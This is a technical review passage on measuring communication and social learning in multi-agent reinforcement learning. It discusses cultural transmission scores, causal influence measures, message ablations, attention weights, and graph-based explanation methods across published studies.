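Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied social information without any message channel in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Nature Communications, 2023), which followed a longer version, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). An agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order it isn't told. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong one. A scripted expert walks the correct route but vanishes and reappears at random during training, so the agent benefits from remembering what it saw.

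The agent has an LSTM with 512 units and a sensor that gives the type and distance of the nearest object in each direction. The expert is just one more object in view, so the channel is physical. The main thing to learn, the order of the spheres, is also physical, and only the cause is social.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure its effect with a cultural transmission score:

```
CT = 1/2 * (A_full - A_solo) / E + 1/2 * (A_half - A_solo) / E
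```

E is the expert's score. The three A values are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the expert but forgets the route | E | E/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | E | E | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order alone | E | E | E | 0 |

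In a small, simple world, agents went through all four rows in turn during training. A score of zero can therefore mean that an agent has learned nothing or that it no longer needs the expert, and we need the underlying scores to tell which. Intermediate scores are ambiguous too. An agent with A_full at 0.85 of E, A_half at 0.65 and A_solo at zero also scores 0.75, although it follows the expert imperfectly and remembers something.

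The score measures the expert's causal effect because it compares episodes with and without the expert. But a higher score in the expert's presence doesn't show what the agent learned from it. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore used a test from research on animal imitation. Visiting the spheres in either direction around the cycle earns the same reward, and the expert demonstrates one direction. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct cycle by the agent went in the demonstrated direction. Nothing in the landscape or the rewards favours that direction, so the agent must have learned it from the expert.

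In another episode, the expert demonstrated a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the expert had gone, although it observes its own reward and was losing points. It relied on social information despite contrary evidence from the environment. Bhoopchand and colleagues find this unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They add that the agent may have memorised either a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, and that moving the spheres when the expert leaves would distinguish the two.

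### Social and goal neurons

To find where the memory represents the expert, the team recorded the LSTM's output in 200 episodes in which the expert vanished at a random step. They call this output the agent's belief state, though it is a hidden state, not the ideal observer's probabilities. They trained a probe with a learned weight for each unit to detect whether the expert was present. A small group of units, which the team named social neurons, received more than 90 per cent of the total weight, and their values changed sharply when the expert vanished.

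The 2022 version describes two "causal interventions" on these neurons. The researchers replaced either the social neurons or all the others with random values, then measured the probe's accuracy. These tests show that the probe relies on the social neurons, but not that the agent does, because the researchers did not change the memory of a running agent. The expert is also often visible to the sensor, so reading its presence from the state is not by itself evidence of memory. The social neurons can't be where the agent stores the demonstrated route, because they signal that the expert is absent while the agent is still following that route from memory.

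An auxiliary attention loss trains the LSTM's output to predict the other player's relative position. Without this loss, agents earned nothing, probes for the expert's presence were far less accurate, and no unit passed the threshold for a social neuron. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that the loss is at least partly responsible for these representations. It may put the information into memory directly, or it may help the agent learn to follow the expert, which makes the information worth keeping. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because agents without the loss also never learned to follow.

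The team also found a goal neuron by looking for units whose activity varied in a distinctive way over an episode. It fires while the agent is inside a sphere, with or without the expert, and whether or not the visit earns a reward. It therefore encodes physical information, but the expert still affects its activity. In the episodes that the 2022 version describes, the neuron fired more weakly when a lone agent lost a point or entered the same sphere twice. When the expert was present, losing a point did not weaken the firing.

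### A transmission score near zero

Ye and colleagues later applied the cultural transmission score to Multi-Agent Craftax. They trained separate agents that could see experts throughout each episode, for the first 50 steps, or never. Hidden experts kept acting in the world, so every agent could still benefit from their tools, and the score measured only the effect of seeing them. The score was −0.056, with an error of 0.083, and −0.010, with an error of 0.080, when training included an extra target about other players.

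Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents did not benefit from social learning, but their test left little room to detect a benefit. Agents that never saw the experts reached 15.44 achievements per episode and the experts reached 15.84, so an agent that matched the experts would have scored only about 0.025. Agents in this game also tended not to stay within sight of each other, which gave them few chances to copy.

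### Designing an experiment that separates the sources

Each source should supply a fact that the other lacks, and the two facts should vary independently. The combining version of the doors task meets both conditions, while the duplicate version makes b and m redundant. In a more complicated game, a researcher can check this by training a classifier to predict the peer's fact from the agent's own observations. The classifier should do no better than chance, like Wu and Xiao's probe for the partner's state at step 0.

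Observations and messages that are independent at the start of an episode may not stay independent. In the foraging game of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, a symbol from the partner can change where an agent moves and therefore what it sees next, so after a few steps its observations depend partly on earlier messages. Wu and Xiao's agents avoid this problem because their answers don't affect what they observe later.

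The facts should also arrive at different steps, and both sources should then go blank, so that anything a probe decodes during the wait comes from memory. The agent must have nowhere else to store the facts. If it can move or leave marks, researchers can reset its position before the wait or add randomness to its movement. If it can see its peer, they have to hide the peer or control the peer's movements as well as its messages.

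Wu and Xiao trained five pairs of agents in a version of their game where one agent's state sometimes changed partway through an episode, at step 2 or 3, and only that agent saw the new value. Two steps after the sender's update, the receiver's answers had shifted towards the new state in all five runs. The receiver's own state had not changed, so the shift shows that the change in the sender's state affected the receiver's choices through the messages.

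Finally, the agents should not share weights. Sharing is common, partly because the same policy may then work for any number of similar agents, as Zhou and colleagues note. But it makes each peer a copy of the agent in a different situation. An agent can then interpret its peer's moves and symbols using its own rules, and the same units may represent both its own goal and its peer's. A probe for the peer's goal might respond to the agent's own goal, and editing the representation of one goal might change the other. Some methods for learning a language between agents assume that the receiver works exactly like the sender.

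Wu and Xiao's agents had separate weights and had to learn each other's codes. Pairing two A agents or two B agents, instead of an A with its trained partner B, reduced the benefit of messages, averaged over both answers, from 0.288 to about 0.04. If agents have to share weights, a researcher can train a probe to read an agent's own state and then test it on the partner's state. If the probe scores well above chance even though the two states are independent, the memory uses overlapping codes for self and peer, and an edit meant for one may affect both.

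## Whether an agent listens to the messages it gets

Wu and Xiao could tell that their agents used messages because the game gave them no other way to learn a partner's state. In most games an agent can also act on what it sees. Researchers have then often argued that agents with a message channel earn more reward than agents without one, so the agents must be communicating. In full, the argument runs:

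1. Agents trained with a channel earn more reward than agents trained without one.
2. The messages cause the gain, and not some other effect of adding the channel.
3. The messages depend on what the sender observes or does.
4. The receiver's behaviour depends on the messages.
5. Therefore the agents communicate.

A higher reward with a channel than without one doesn't prove that agents use the messages. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that a channel also gives the network extra capacity, which might help it learn even if no agent uses the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) is less strict and accepts a higher reward as sufficient evidence of communication. We can settle the question for a given game by training a second group of agents that receive random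 symbols through the same channel. These agents have the same extra inputs and weights, so if real messages still give an advantage, it comes from their content.

Reward gain is still used to measure listening, for example in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper also describes an episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and at the next step a teammate turns round and heads for the prey. This is only one episode, but it is more direct evidence of listening than reward gain, because the teammate could not see the prey itself.

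Lowe and colleagues give separate names to the sender's part and the receiver's part. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages over an episode depend statistically on its observations or its actions. It shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving a vector of zeros:

```
distance( policy(o, m), policy(o, 0) ) > 0
```

The distance here is between the courses of behaviour that would follow, so a reaction many steps later counts. Almost any two agents with a communication channel will meet both definitions to some degree, so researchers need to measure how much the agents signal and listen.

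### Messages that predict actions and change almost nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games. In each round, both agents saw a table giving both their rewards for every combination of their actions. They took turns sending one symbol each, then acted at the same time. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten symbols.

The agents did not learn to signal when the table stayed the same in every round, but when each round had a new random table, their messages began to predict their own next actions. The results table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its action in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, which is also the maximum for two actions.

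| Condition during training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets random symbols instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, an agent's messages could not reach its partner, yet they predicted the agent's own actions just as well. The average reward with two actions was also nearly the same, at 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with random ones.

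To test whether agents listen to messages, Lowe and colleagues changed the message in 1,000 test games and checked whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. Although the agents were signaling, changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3 per cent of games with two actions, 97.9 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with eight.

The other two rows of the table suggest the cause. In the standard design, the action and message outputs share the same hidden layers. For the agent to choose well, the last of these layers has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A message output connected to that layer will then tend to produce different symbols for different actions, even if its weights are random. With separate networks for actions and messages, most of the effect disappeared.

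LSTM agents often use a single LSTM to produce both their moves and their messages, as in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019). In such an agent, a message may predict the sender's next move only because both come from the same LSTM.

The receivers ignored their partners' messages, which added little to what the receivers could already infer from the payoff table. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the partner's action with and without the message, and accuracy was about the same. The board makes messages redundant in the same way in the duplicate version of the doors task.

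In another experiment, the agents also received the actions and messages of the previous five rounds. Their messages again predicted their own actions, with or without scrambling, but not when the networks were separate. The signaling result therefore also holds for agents with a record of the past, but the experiment doesn't show whether those agents listened.

### Three measures at the two doors

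The common measures all use the mutual information between a message m and an action a:

```
I(m ; a) = sum over a and m of  p(a, m) * log[ p(a, m) / (p(a) * p(m)) ]
```

They differ in whose action they count and where the probabilities come from.

| Measure | Action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency (SC) | The sender's own | Counts pooled over many episodes |
| Instantaneous coordination (IC) | The receiver's next action | Counts pooled over many episodes |
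| Causal influence of communication (CIC), one-step | The receiver's next action | The receiver's policy under each possible message, within one game; then an average over games |

SC measures signaling, and it is the quantity in the matrix-game table above. The other two are meant to measure listening.

Suppose for now that the receiver in the doors task chooses as soon as the message arrives, and that the peer sees the bit m and always reports it correctly. If the peer also walks to the side that matches m, SC is one bit, whatever the receiver does.

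In the combining version, m alone carries no information about the right door, so IC, which pools all boards, is zero. But the door always equals m when b = 0 and is always the opposite when b = 1, so with the board fixed, the message carries one bit about the choice.

Lowe and colleagues give a similar example. One agent truthfully announces its action, and the other uses a random payoff table to pick the best response. Across many tables, both responses follow each message equally often, so IC is zero even though the second agent relies on the message every time.

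IC can also be too high. In the duplicate version, m always equals b, so the message perfectly predicts the choice of a receiver that looks only at its board, and IC is one bit. This receiver is a counterexample to Lowe and colleagues' claim that a positive IC is sufficient evidence of listening. IC can be positive without listening whenever sender and receiver observe related things.

Another check is whether the weights that connect the message to the receiver's network are all zero. If they are, the receiver cannot be listening, but non-zero weights are only weak evidence that it is. In the matrix games, the weights for messages were about as large as the weights for the payoff table.

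### A sender that is certain what to send

CIC avoids both of IC's errors by changing the message while everything else in the game stays the same. It has a weakness of its own, which follows from the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues print. For each possible message, the algorithm computes

```
p(a, m) = receiver's policy(a | o_receiver, m) * sender's policy(m | o_sender)
```

and puts the result into the formula for mutual information. Suppose the sender's observation fully determines its message, as in the doors task. Within one game, the message it sends has probability 1 and every other message has probability 0. Then p(a) equals p(a | m), the fraction inside the logarithm is 1, and its logarithm is 0. The other messages have zero weight. So CIC is zero for every possible receiver, including one that opens a different door whenever the message changes.

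Nearly the same problem arises when the peer almost always sends the same symbol for a given observation. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, CIC in the combining version is only 0.08 bits. Training tends to produce such senders, because a clear code gives each observation its own symbol.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, noticed this problem. In their example, agent A almost always says u, and agent B repeats whatever it hears. B depends entirely on A, but the mutual information between their messages is close to zero. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore give every possible message the same weight, however likely the sender is to send it.

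| Receiver | IC | CIC, sender's own probabilities | CIC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining, uses both bits | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Duplicate, ignores the message | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate, ignores the board | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Only equal weights give the right answer in all three rows. With them, however, the receiver may get messages that the sender would never send in that situation, such as a bit that contradicts the board in the duplicate version. Equal weights therefore measure how far messages *could* move the receiver, which may be further than they move it in ordinary play.

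Lowe and colleagues describe CIC as both necessary and sufficient for listening. They do not discuss a sender that is certain which message to send, and "necessary" is wrong for the formula as printed. Judging by their published scores, however, they seem to have used equal weights in practice. A message that makes no difference should score zero, but the minimum scores they report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the number of symbols in each game (4, 6 and 10). A calculation with equal weights that left the message's probability out of the numerator would add exactly these amounts. With the sender's own probabilities, the same error would have added the entropy of the messages, which averaged only 1.116 in the smallest games. With the minimum subtracted, the average influence was 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000, so the finding that receivers mostly ignored their partners still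 holds.

All these measures count bad influence as well as good. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses a narrower measure of listening, which counts how often an agent switches from a wrong decision to the right one once the messages arrive. It leaves out cases in which a message turns a right decision into a wrong one.

### Rewarding agents for their influence

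*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses causal influence both to train agents and to analyse them. Five agents, each with a 128-cell LSTM and its own weights, played two games in which apples give reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. In both games, each agent gains by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

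In the version with messages, every agent sends one symbol per step. The reward for influence compares two sets of probabilities for another agent's next action:

```
influence of k on j = KL( p(a_j | m_k, s_j, u_j)  ||  p(a_j | s_j, u_j) )
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here m_k is the symbol that agent k sent, s_j is what agent j sees and u_j is the state of j's LSTM. Jaques and colleagues get the second set of probabilities by trying other symbols that k could have sent and averaging j's responses. The sender receives the sum of these influences over all the other agents.

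For most of training, agents with the influence reward earned more as a group than agents whose message output was trained only on the reward for apples. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message output only on influence.

An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. IC was low over whole episodes but high in the steps where influence was at least average. Averaging over an episode can therefore miss a few decisive messages.

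Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because the receiver's action output is trained only on the game's own reward and the receiver is free to ignore messages that don't help. Agents that were more open to influence did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these correlations come from 100 runs with different settings and random starts, and a run that trains well for any reason could make agents both more open to influence and better at collecting apples. The argument also depends on receivers having learned to ignore bad messages, but Wu and Xiao's receivers responded to symbols from strangers and often did worse than when they received no messages.

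The reward did not help in every task. Eccles and colleagues tried it on a task in which two agents each see a different handwritten digit and the second agent has to name the sum. The agents did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs. A separate reward for signaling worked in 98 per cent of runs, and a reward that pushed the listener to react to messages worked in 88 per cent. Their explanation is that a sender can maximise its influence on a given listener with messages unrelated to what the sender sees. Greater influence goes with more informative messages only in some games.

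#### A signal without a message

In an earlier experiment with no message channel, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for the influence of their *actions* on other agents. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about as they waited for apples. A neighbour whose view did not reach the apples could therefore infer that one had appeared when this agent set off, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from its standing still that there were none yet.

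The researchers found this by watching episodes that scored high on influence, so their reading of the code is an interpretation. They measured the influence itself by replacing the agent's action and recomputing its neighbour's probabilities. SC, IC and CIC as defined above would not have detected this influence, since no agent sent a symbol.

Influence through actions also includes much that isn't signalling. In a test game, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped. Agents trained for reward alone never opened it, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88 per cent of episodes. Opening the box changes what the other agent can do, which raises the influence score just as a signal would.

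### Blocking messages and erasing memory

A common test of a trained team is to cut the channel and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against this because a network may fail on inputs it never saw in training, such as a message of all zeros, even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training separate teams with and without communication. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which studies agents that plan paths around each other, notes that changing a trained team's messages measures what that team relies on, not what a team could achieve if it had trained without them. One of its tests shuffles complete messages among the agents, so they receive messages that look normal but were not assembled for them. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

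In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), two agents on a fully visible six-by-six grid succeeded in 89.4 per cent of episodes with their own messages and in 88.6 per cent when every message was 0. This difference of 0.8 percentage points is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the result "confirms the messages are actively used". The paper also reports that the receiver moved right 38 per cent of the time after a 0 and 29 per cent after a 1, but these are pooled counts of the kind that IC uses, so both agents may have been reacting to the same grid.

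Averages over whole episodes can hide short periods when an agent depends on messages, as they did for influence in Cleanup. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual steps at which messages matter. Two agents play a version of Pong with two balls, and neither can see the other. At each step, the researchers tried every possible message and recorded the largest change in the receiver's action probabilities. They then replaced messages with noise only at selected steps.

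| Steps with noise | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 844 |
| Only steps where the message hardly affects the action | 803 |
| Only steps where it does affect the action | 444 |
| All | 460 |

The sensitive steps account for nearly all of the loss. In the other steps, each agent can presumably tell where to go from the balls alone. The method worked less well with long messages in a second game, where agents that sent four symbols at a time did little better with real messages than with noise.

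Bouchacourt and Baroni ablated communication and memory separately, which few others have done. In their game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns either sending one of ten symbols or ending the game by choosing a tool. Both earn a reward if the chosen tool is the better one for the fruit. The agents have a simple recurrent memory, which the researchers can erase at every turn. The researchers trained a set of agents in each condition.

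| | Messages blocked | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory erased | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| Memory kept | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, but agents with neither messages nor memory still did well because some tools are better than others for most fruits. Reporting only the 97.4 per cent would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of communication. Messages add 12.1 points without memory and 8.9 with it, while memory adds 3.7 points without messages and only 0.5 with them. Messages and memory partly replace each other, so the interaction term from the discussion of attribution is negative, at about −3 points.

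Memory helps even agents that receive no messages, though it isn't obvious why, since neither the fruit nor the tools change during a game. Bouchacourt and Baroni inspected some games and found that the agents were communicating through turn-taking. For example, the agent with the tools would let the game continue if the first tool had a round end, and its partner could remember how the game had gone and infer the tool's shape. Because agents could still communicate this way when their symbols were blocked, the "messages blocked" column understates what communication contributes.

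They also measured influence with equal weights, counting changes in both the receiver's choice and its reply. The influence of the fruit player on the tool player was 5.0 without memory and 3.0 with it, compared with about 0.1 when messages were blocked. They attribute the fall from 5.0 to 3.0 to turn-taking. Another possible reason is that the measure covers only the next turn, so it would not count a symbol that an agent with memory stores and uses two turns later.

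### When the policy seems to ignore its messages

*What are you saying?*, by Meli, Morasso and colleagues, describes a case in which two methods disagreed. Three agents have to reach three targets without colliding, and each receives the others' learned messages. When integrated gradients was applied to one agent's trained policy, it attributed no significant part of any action to the messages. It attributed most of the agent's behavior to its velocity and the position of a target.

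The researchers then recorded how positions, velocities and messages changed over time and ran a causal discovery algorithm on the recordings. This kind of algorithm looks for variables that help predict others at the same or a later step, after accounting for the remaining variables. It found links between each of two agents' messages and the other's position and velocity. These two agents were heading for targets close together, where a collision was most likely. Meli and colleagues conclude that messages affect behaviour indirectly, in a way that the map from inputs to actions does not show.

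This is puzzling, because a message can affect the receiver's movement only through the receiver's actions. Messages may matter at a few critical moments that the attributions did not pick out. The effect could also take several steps, with one agent's message first changing another's message. A less interesting possibility is that a message predicts the other agent's movement without causing it, because each agent's message reflects its own situation and agents near each other are in related situations.

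The algorithm rules this out only if the recordings include every common cause. It also assumes that every cause leaves a statistical trace. That assumption can fail, as in the combining version of the doors task, where the message and the door look unrelated until we take the board into account. The authors call their tests preliminary. Changing a message just before a near-collision and watching whether the receiver still swerves would show which explanation is right.

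### Messages stored now and used later

So far, the receiver has chosen a door as soon as the message m arrived. In the task as first described, it waits several steps before choosing. One-step CIC then fails, giving a score of zero at every step even though m decides the outcome. Changing m when it arrives doesn't affect the next action, because the receiver has nothing to do yet. By the time the receiver chooses a door, the latest message is blank, and changing that message doesn't affect the choice either.

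The influence reward also misses the effect of earlier symbols, because it holds the receiver's LSTM state fixed to isolate the effect of the latest one. That state includes everything the earlier symbols wrote into memory, so the comparison leaves it out.

In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) built a game in which nearly all influence is of this kind. A teacher and a student see the same series of observations, and the teacher sends a symbol with each one. Then the teacher alone sees one of the observations again and sends a symbol, and the student has to say which observation it was. In one version of training, the channel swaps the symbols around differently in every episode. The student cannot learn a fixed code, so its LSTM has to store which symbol went with which observation until the end of the episode, the only point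 at which the early symbols matter.

To detect this, Cope and Schoots propose checking whether a message raises the mutual information between the memory and an *earlier* observation, as it would if the final symbol made the receiver recall the observation it stands for. The measure suits their game but not every case of delayed use. In the combining version, a receiver may hold b until the message arrives and then keep only the answer. The memory's information about b would fall from one bit to zero just as the receiver uses the message.

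Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to the whole history of messages:

```
multi-step CIC = KL( p(a_t | all observations, actions and messages so far)
                     ||  p(a_t | all observations and actions so far) )
```

For the second set of probabilities, they run the agent's network through the same episode from the beginning, replacing every message with zeros so that its memory contains no messages either. They also train the network to predict what the agent normally does from this reduced history, so that the zeros are a familiar input. At the doors in the combining version, the right door has a probability of 1 given the full history and 1/2 given the reduced history, so multi-step CIC is one bit.

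The measure still misses two kinds of influence. In the duplicate version, b always equals m, so a network trained in this way can predict the choice from b, and the score is then zero even for a receiver that normally relies on the message. The measure also misses messages that the agent has stored in the world, because the observations and actions stay as recorded. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the mover's position recorded the earlier symbols, so the reduced history would still reveal them.

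Rerunning the episode with a different message deals with both problems. Suppose the message arrives at step t and we want to know its effect k steps later:

```
influence at delay k = 1/2 * sum over a of | p(a at t+k, real message) - p(a at t+k, other message) |
```

The result is 0 if the message makes no difference and 1 if it changes the action completely. We can do the rerun in two ways. If we keep all later observations and actions as recorded, the result measures only the message's influence through memory, meaning the LSTM's state. If we let the agent act and the environment respond, the result also includes influence through what the agent did and saw in between. In the doors task, both methods give 1 when the agent chooses. For the mover without a memory, the first method gives 0 after the initial step, and the second shows that the mover ends up at a different square.

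When we replace a message to test whether an agent listens to it, the substitute should be a message the same sender sent at a similar point in another episode. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of language models that exchange internal states, uses such substitutes to separate the effect of getting any message from the effect of getting a particular one. If the sender repeats a message, we have to replace every copy, or the next unreplaced copy will undo the change.

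Trying every message at every step takes a lot of computation, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's policy and following the receiver for a limited time. The noise test from Pong takes less computation and could be run first. The Pong agents had no memory, so a message mattered only if it affected the action at that step. Wolff and colleagues note that with recurrence one would also have to follow the message's effect on the hidden state. If noise at steps where messages didn't affect the immediate action made an LSTM agent play much worse, the agent would probably be storing messages at those steps for later use.

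A test by Eccles and colleagues comes close to measuring influence over time in LSTM agents. In their game Treasure Hunt, one agent can find the treasure but not reach it, and the other can reach it but sees only a small area. After 100 steps, the researchers replaced the messages with a constant symbol, the one that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical trained pair, the second agent then got near the end of that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone. The symbol clearly directs the agent, but because it arrived at every step, the agent could have reacted to each copy without remembering earlier ones. Sending it once and then going back to an uninformative symbol would show how much the LSTM had kept.

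## Tracing influence through a network of agents

The receiver at the doors has had only one peer so far. In a larger team, several peers may send messages at the same step, and the receiver usually merges them into one vector and feeds it to its LSTM. A peer may also pass on a fact it received in an earlier message and kept in memory. A one-step measure such as CIC would then capture only the influence of the last peer to speak, not that of the fact's source.

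### Averaged messages

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which every agent broadcasts its hidden state and receives the average of the others. With J agents, agent j receives

```
c_j = 1/(J - 1) * (sum of h_k over all peers k)

contribution of peer k = C h_k / (J - 1)
```

The learned matrix C turns the average of what the peers send into input for the receiver's network. Anyone who has recorded all the hidden states can calculate exactly what each peer added, but the receiver can't, because it receives only the average. If one peer sends +1 and another −1, the average is 0, just as if both had sent 0.

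In the main traffic task, up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car sees only the three-by-three block around it and can either advance or brake. An episode fails if any cars collide. With LSTMs, 1.6 per cent of episodes failed when cars used CommNet, compared with 9.4 per cent when they could not communicate.

To see what the cars were communicating, Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the vectors C h next to the hidden states they came from. The hidden states varied widely, but many of these vectors were close to zero. The cars with near-zero vectors still broadcast their full hidden state, but C removed most of it. A probe trained on the broadcast state could therefore find information that barely reaches any receiver.

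The vectors that were not near zero formed clusters. Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded positions and messages whenever one of them braked. In three of the clusters, the message consistently came from a car at one location (or, for one cluster, a pair of locations). It also correlated strongly with the other car braking where this would help avoid a collision.

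This looks like a warning signal, but the evidence is only a correlation. The car might instead brake because it sees the other one, or because it has learned to give way at that spot. The cars did have fixed habits like this, since those arriving from the left never yielded. A direct test would replace one of these messages with a near-zero one and check whether the other car still brakes.

### Gates that control when an agent speaks

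In IC3Net, a learned gate can silence an agent. Singh and colleagues studied these gates in a game where predators search for a stationary prey. The prey, also a learning agent, earned reward until a predator found it, and it learned to stay silent. Predators that gained from each other's success communicated almost all the time, while predators that competed for the reward communicated only until they reached the prey.

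An agent's peers may ignore its message even when its gate is open. A silent agent can still influence its peers, because they may have stored its earlier messages. Its silence may also inform them. IC3Net divides the sum of messages by the number of other agents, silent or not, so the average tends to shrink when one of them stops sending. A competing predator that goes silent on reaching the prey could therefore reveal that it has arrived.

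Kaman calls this gate a black box because it doesn't show why an agent communicates at a given moment. Kaman's replacement computes a "belief" vector from each agent's hidden state and lets two agents communicate when their vectors differ by more than a threshold. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten agents, teams with the best threshold succeeded in 42 per cent of episodes, compared with 31 per cent for IC3Net. However, Kaman's IC3Net teams needed 75.3 steps on average, while Singh and colleagues reported 52.4 on a grid of that size, so Kaman may not have tested IC3Net at its best.

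The new gate may also be harder to interpret than it seems. Kaman says the policy's training signal shapes the belief vectors, but in the design as described, these vectors feed only the gate, which passes back no gradient. So a large difference between two vectors need not mean that the agents disagree about where the prey is.

### Do attention weights show whom an agent heeds?

TarMAC weights each message by how well its signature matches the receiver's query:

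```
weight_k = softmax over k of ( query . signature_k / sqrt(d) )
c        = sum over k of weight_k * value_k
```

Here value_k is the content of the message, d is the length of the signature, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An agent can also give weight to its own message.

The weights often make sense to an observer. In one game, Das and colleagues gave each of four agents a colour to find. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to weight agent 2's messages heavily and later reached the blue target.

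Das and colleagues also trained agents that averaged their messages instead of using attention. When all four agents were looking for red on a 50-by-50 grid, both versions succeeded in 89.5 per cent of episodes, so attention made no difference to success there, even if its weights looked selective. When the agents had different targets, attention raised success from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent.

A weight measures how much of a message enters the receiver, but the message's effect also depends on its content and on how the receiver's policy uses it. For example, a receiver might get messages from three peers and choose door 1 if their weighted sum is positive.

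| Peer | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | +2 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 |

The sum is +0.20, so the receiver picks door 1. Peer A gets most of the attention but contributes nothing to the sum. If B's value changes to −2, the sum becomes −0.40 and the receiver picks door 0.

Peer A can still affect the choice by taking attention away from the other peers. Suppose the receiver's own board adds −0.50, so the total is −0.30 and the receiver chooses door 0. Setting A's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. But if we remove A from the softmax, the other weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, the messages add +1.00, and the receiver switches to door 1. Blanking a peer's message and cutting the link to that peer can therefore have different effects on the choice.

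A low weight doesn't rule out influence either. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so some of each agent's state always reaches the others, as Das and colleagues point out.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested attention weights in models that process text. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and the paper also constructed very different weights that gave effectively the same prediction. Simple feed-forward encoders did better on these tests. In a team of recurrent agents, several peers may hold the same fact in their hidden states, so moving attention weight from one peer to another might also change little. *HyLaT* (2026), which examines attention between language-model agents, also cautions that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations.

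TarMAC agents can also exchange messages twice before they act. On the harder traffic task, adding the second round raised success from 84.6 to 97.1 per cent. An agent's second message can include information it received in the first round, so information can pass from one agent to another through a third. The attention weights from the second round show only the last step of that path.

### Explaining policies on a graph

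A graph neural network treats agents as nodes and the links between them as edges, and each layer updates every node from its neighbours. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* that one kind of graph network needs N layers to use information from N links away. This applies to a single pass through the network. Recurrent agents can use distant information with only one layer by storing what they receive and passing it on at the next step, so information can travel one link per step.

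To pass on a fact, an agent must remember it, even though it may be useless for the agent's own choices. Huang and colleagues argue that reward alone may not teach an agent to keep such information about its teammates. They therefore also train their LSTM agents to predict teammates' movements and future rewards.

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025, AAMAS conference) tests three methods for finding the most influential links in a team. GraphMask looks for the smallest set of links that nearly preserves the output, and it keeps or drops each link completely. GNNExplainer scores each link between 0 and 1, choosing the scores so that the selected links carry as much information as possible about the output. AttentionExplainer reports the attention weights.

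The teams had three, four or five agents, which could not sense each other and had to navigate to their goals, pass through a gap in a wall, or find a landmark. A good explanation selects links that are both necessary and sufficient for the output F:

```
necessity = | F(all links) - F(all links except those selected) |    higher is better
shortfall = | F(all links) - F(selected links only) |                lower is better
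```

GNNExplainer had the best difference between these two scores on ordinary policies, and GraphMask tended to have the worst. Kailas and colleagues then trained new policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes each agent to concentrate on a few others. On these policies, AttentionExplainer beat GNNExplainer in every task and at every team size. Task performance mostly changed little, but for the four-agent team at the gap, the share of episodes without collisions between agents fell from 58 to 32 per cent.

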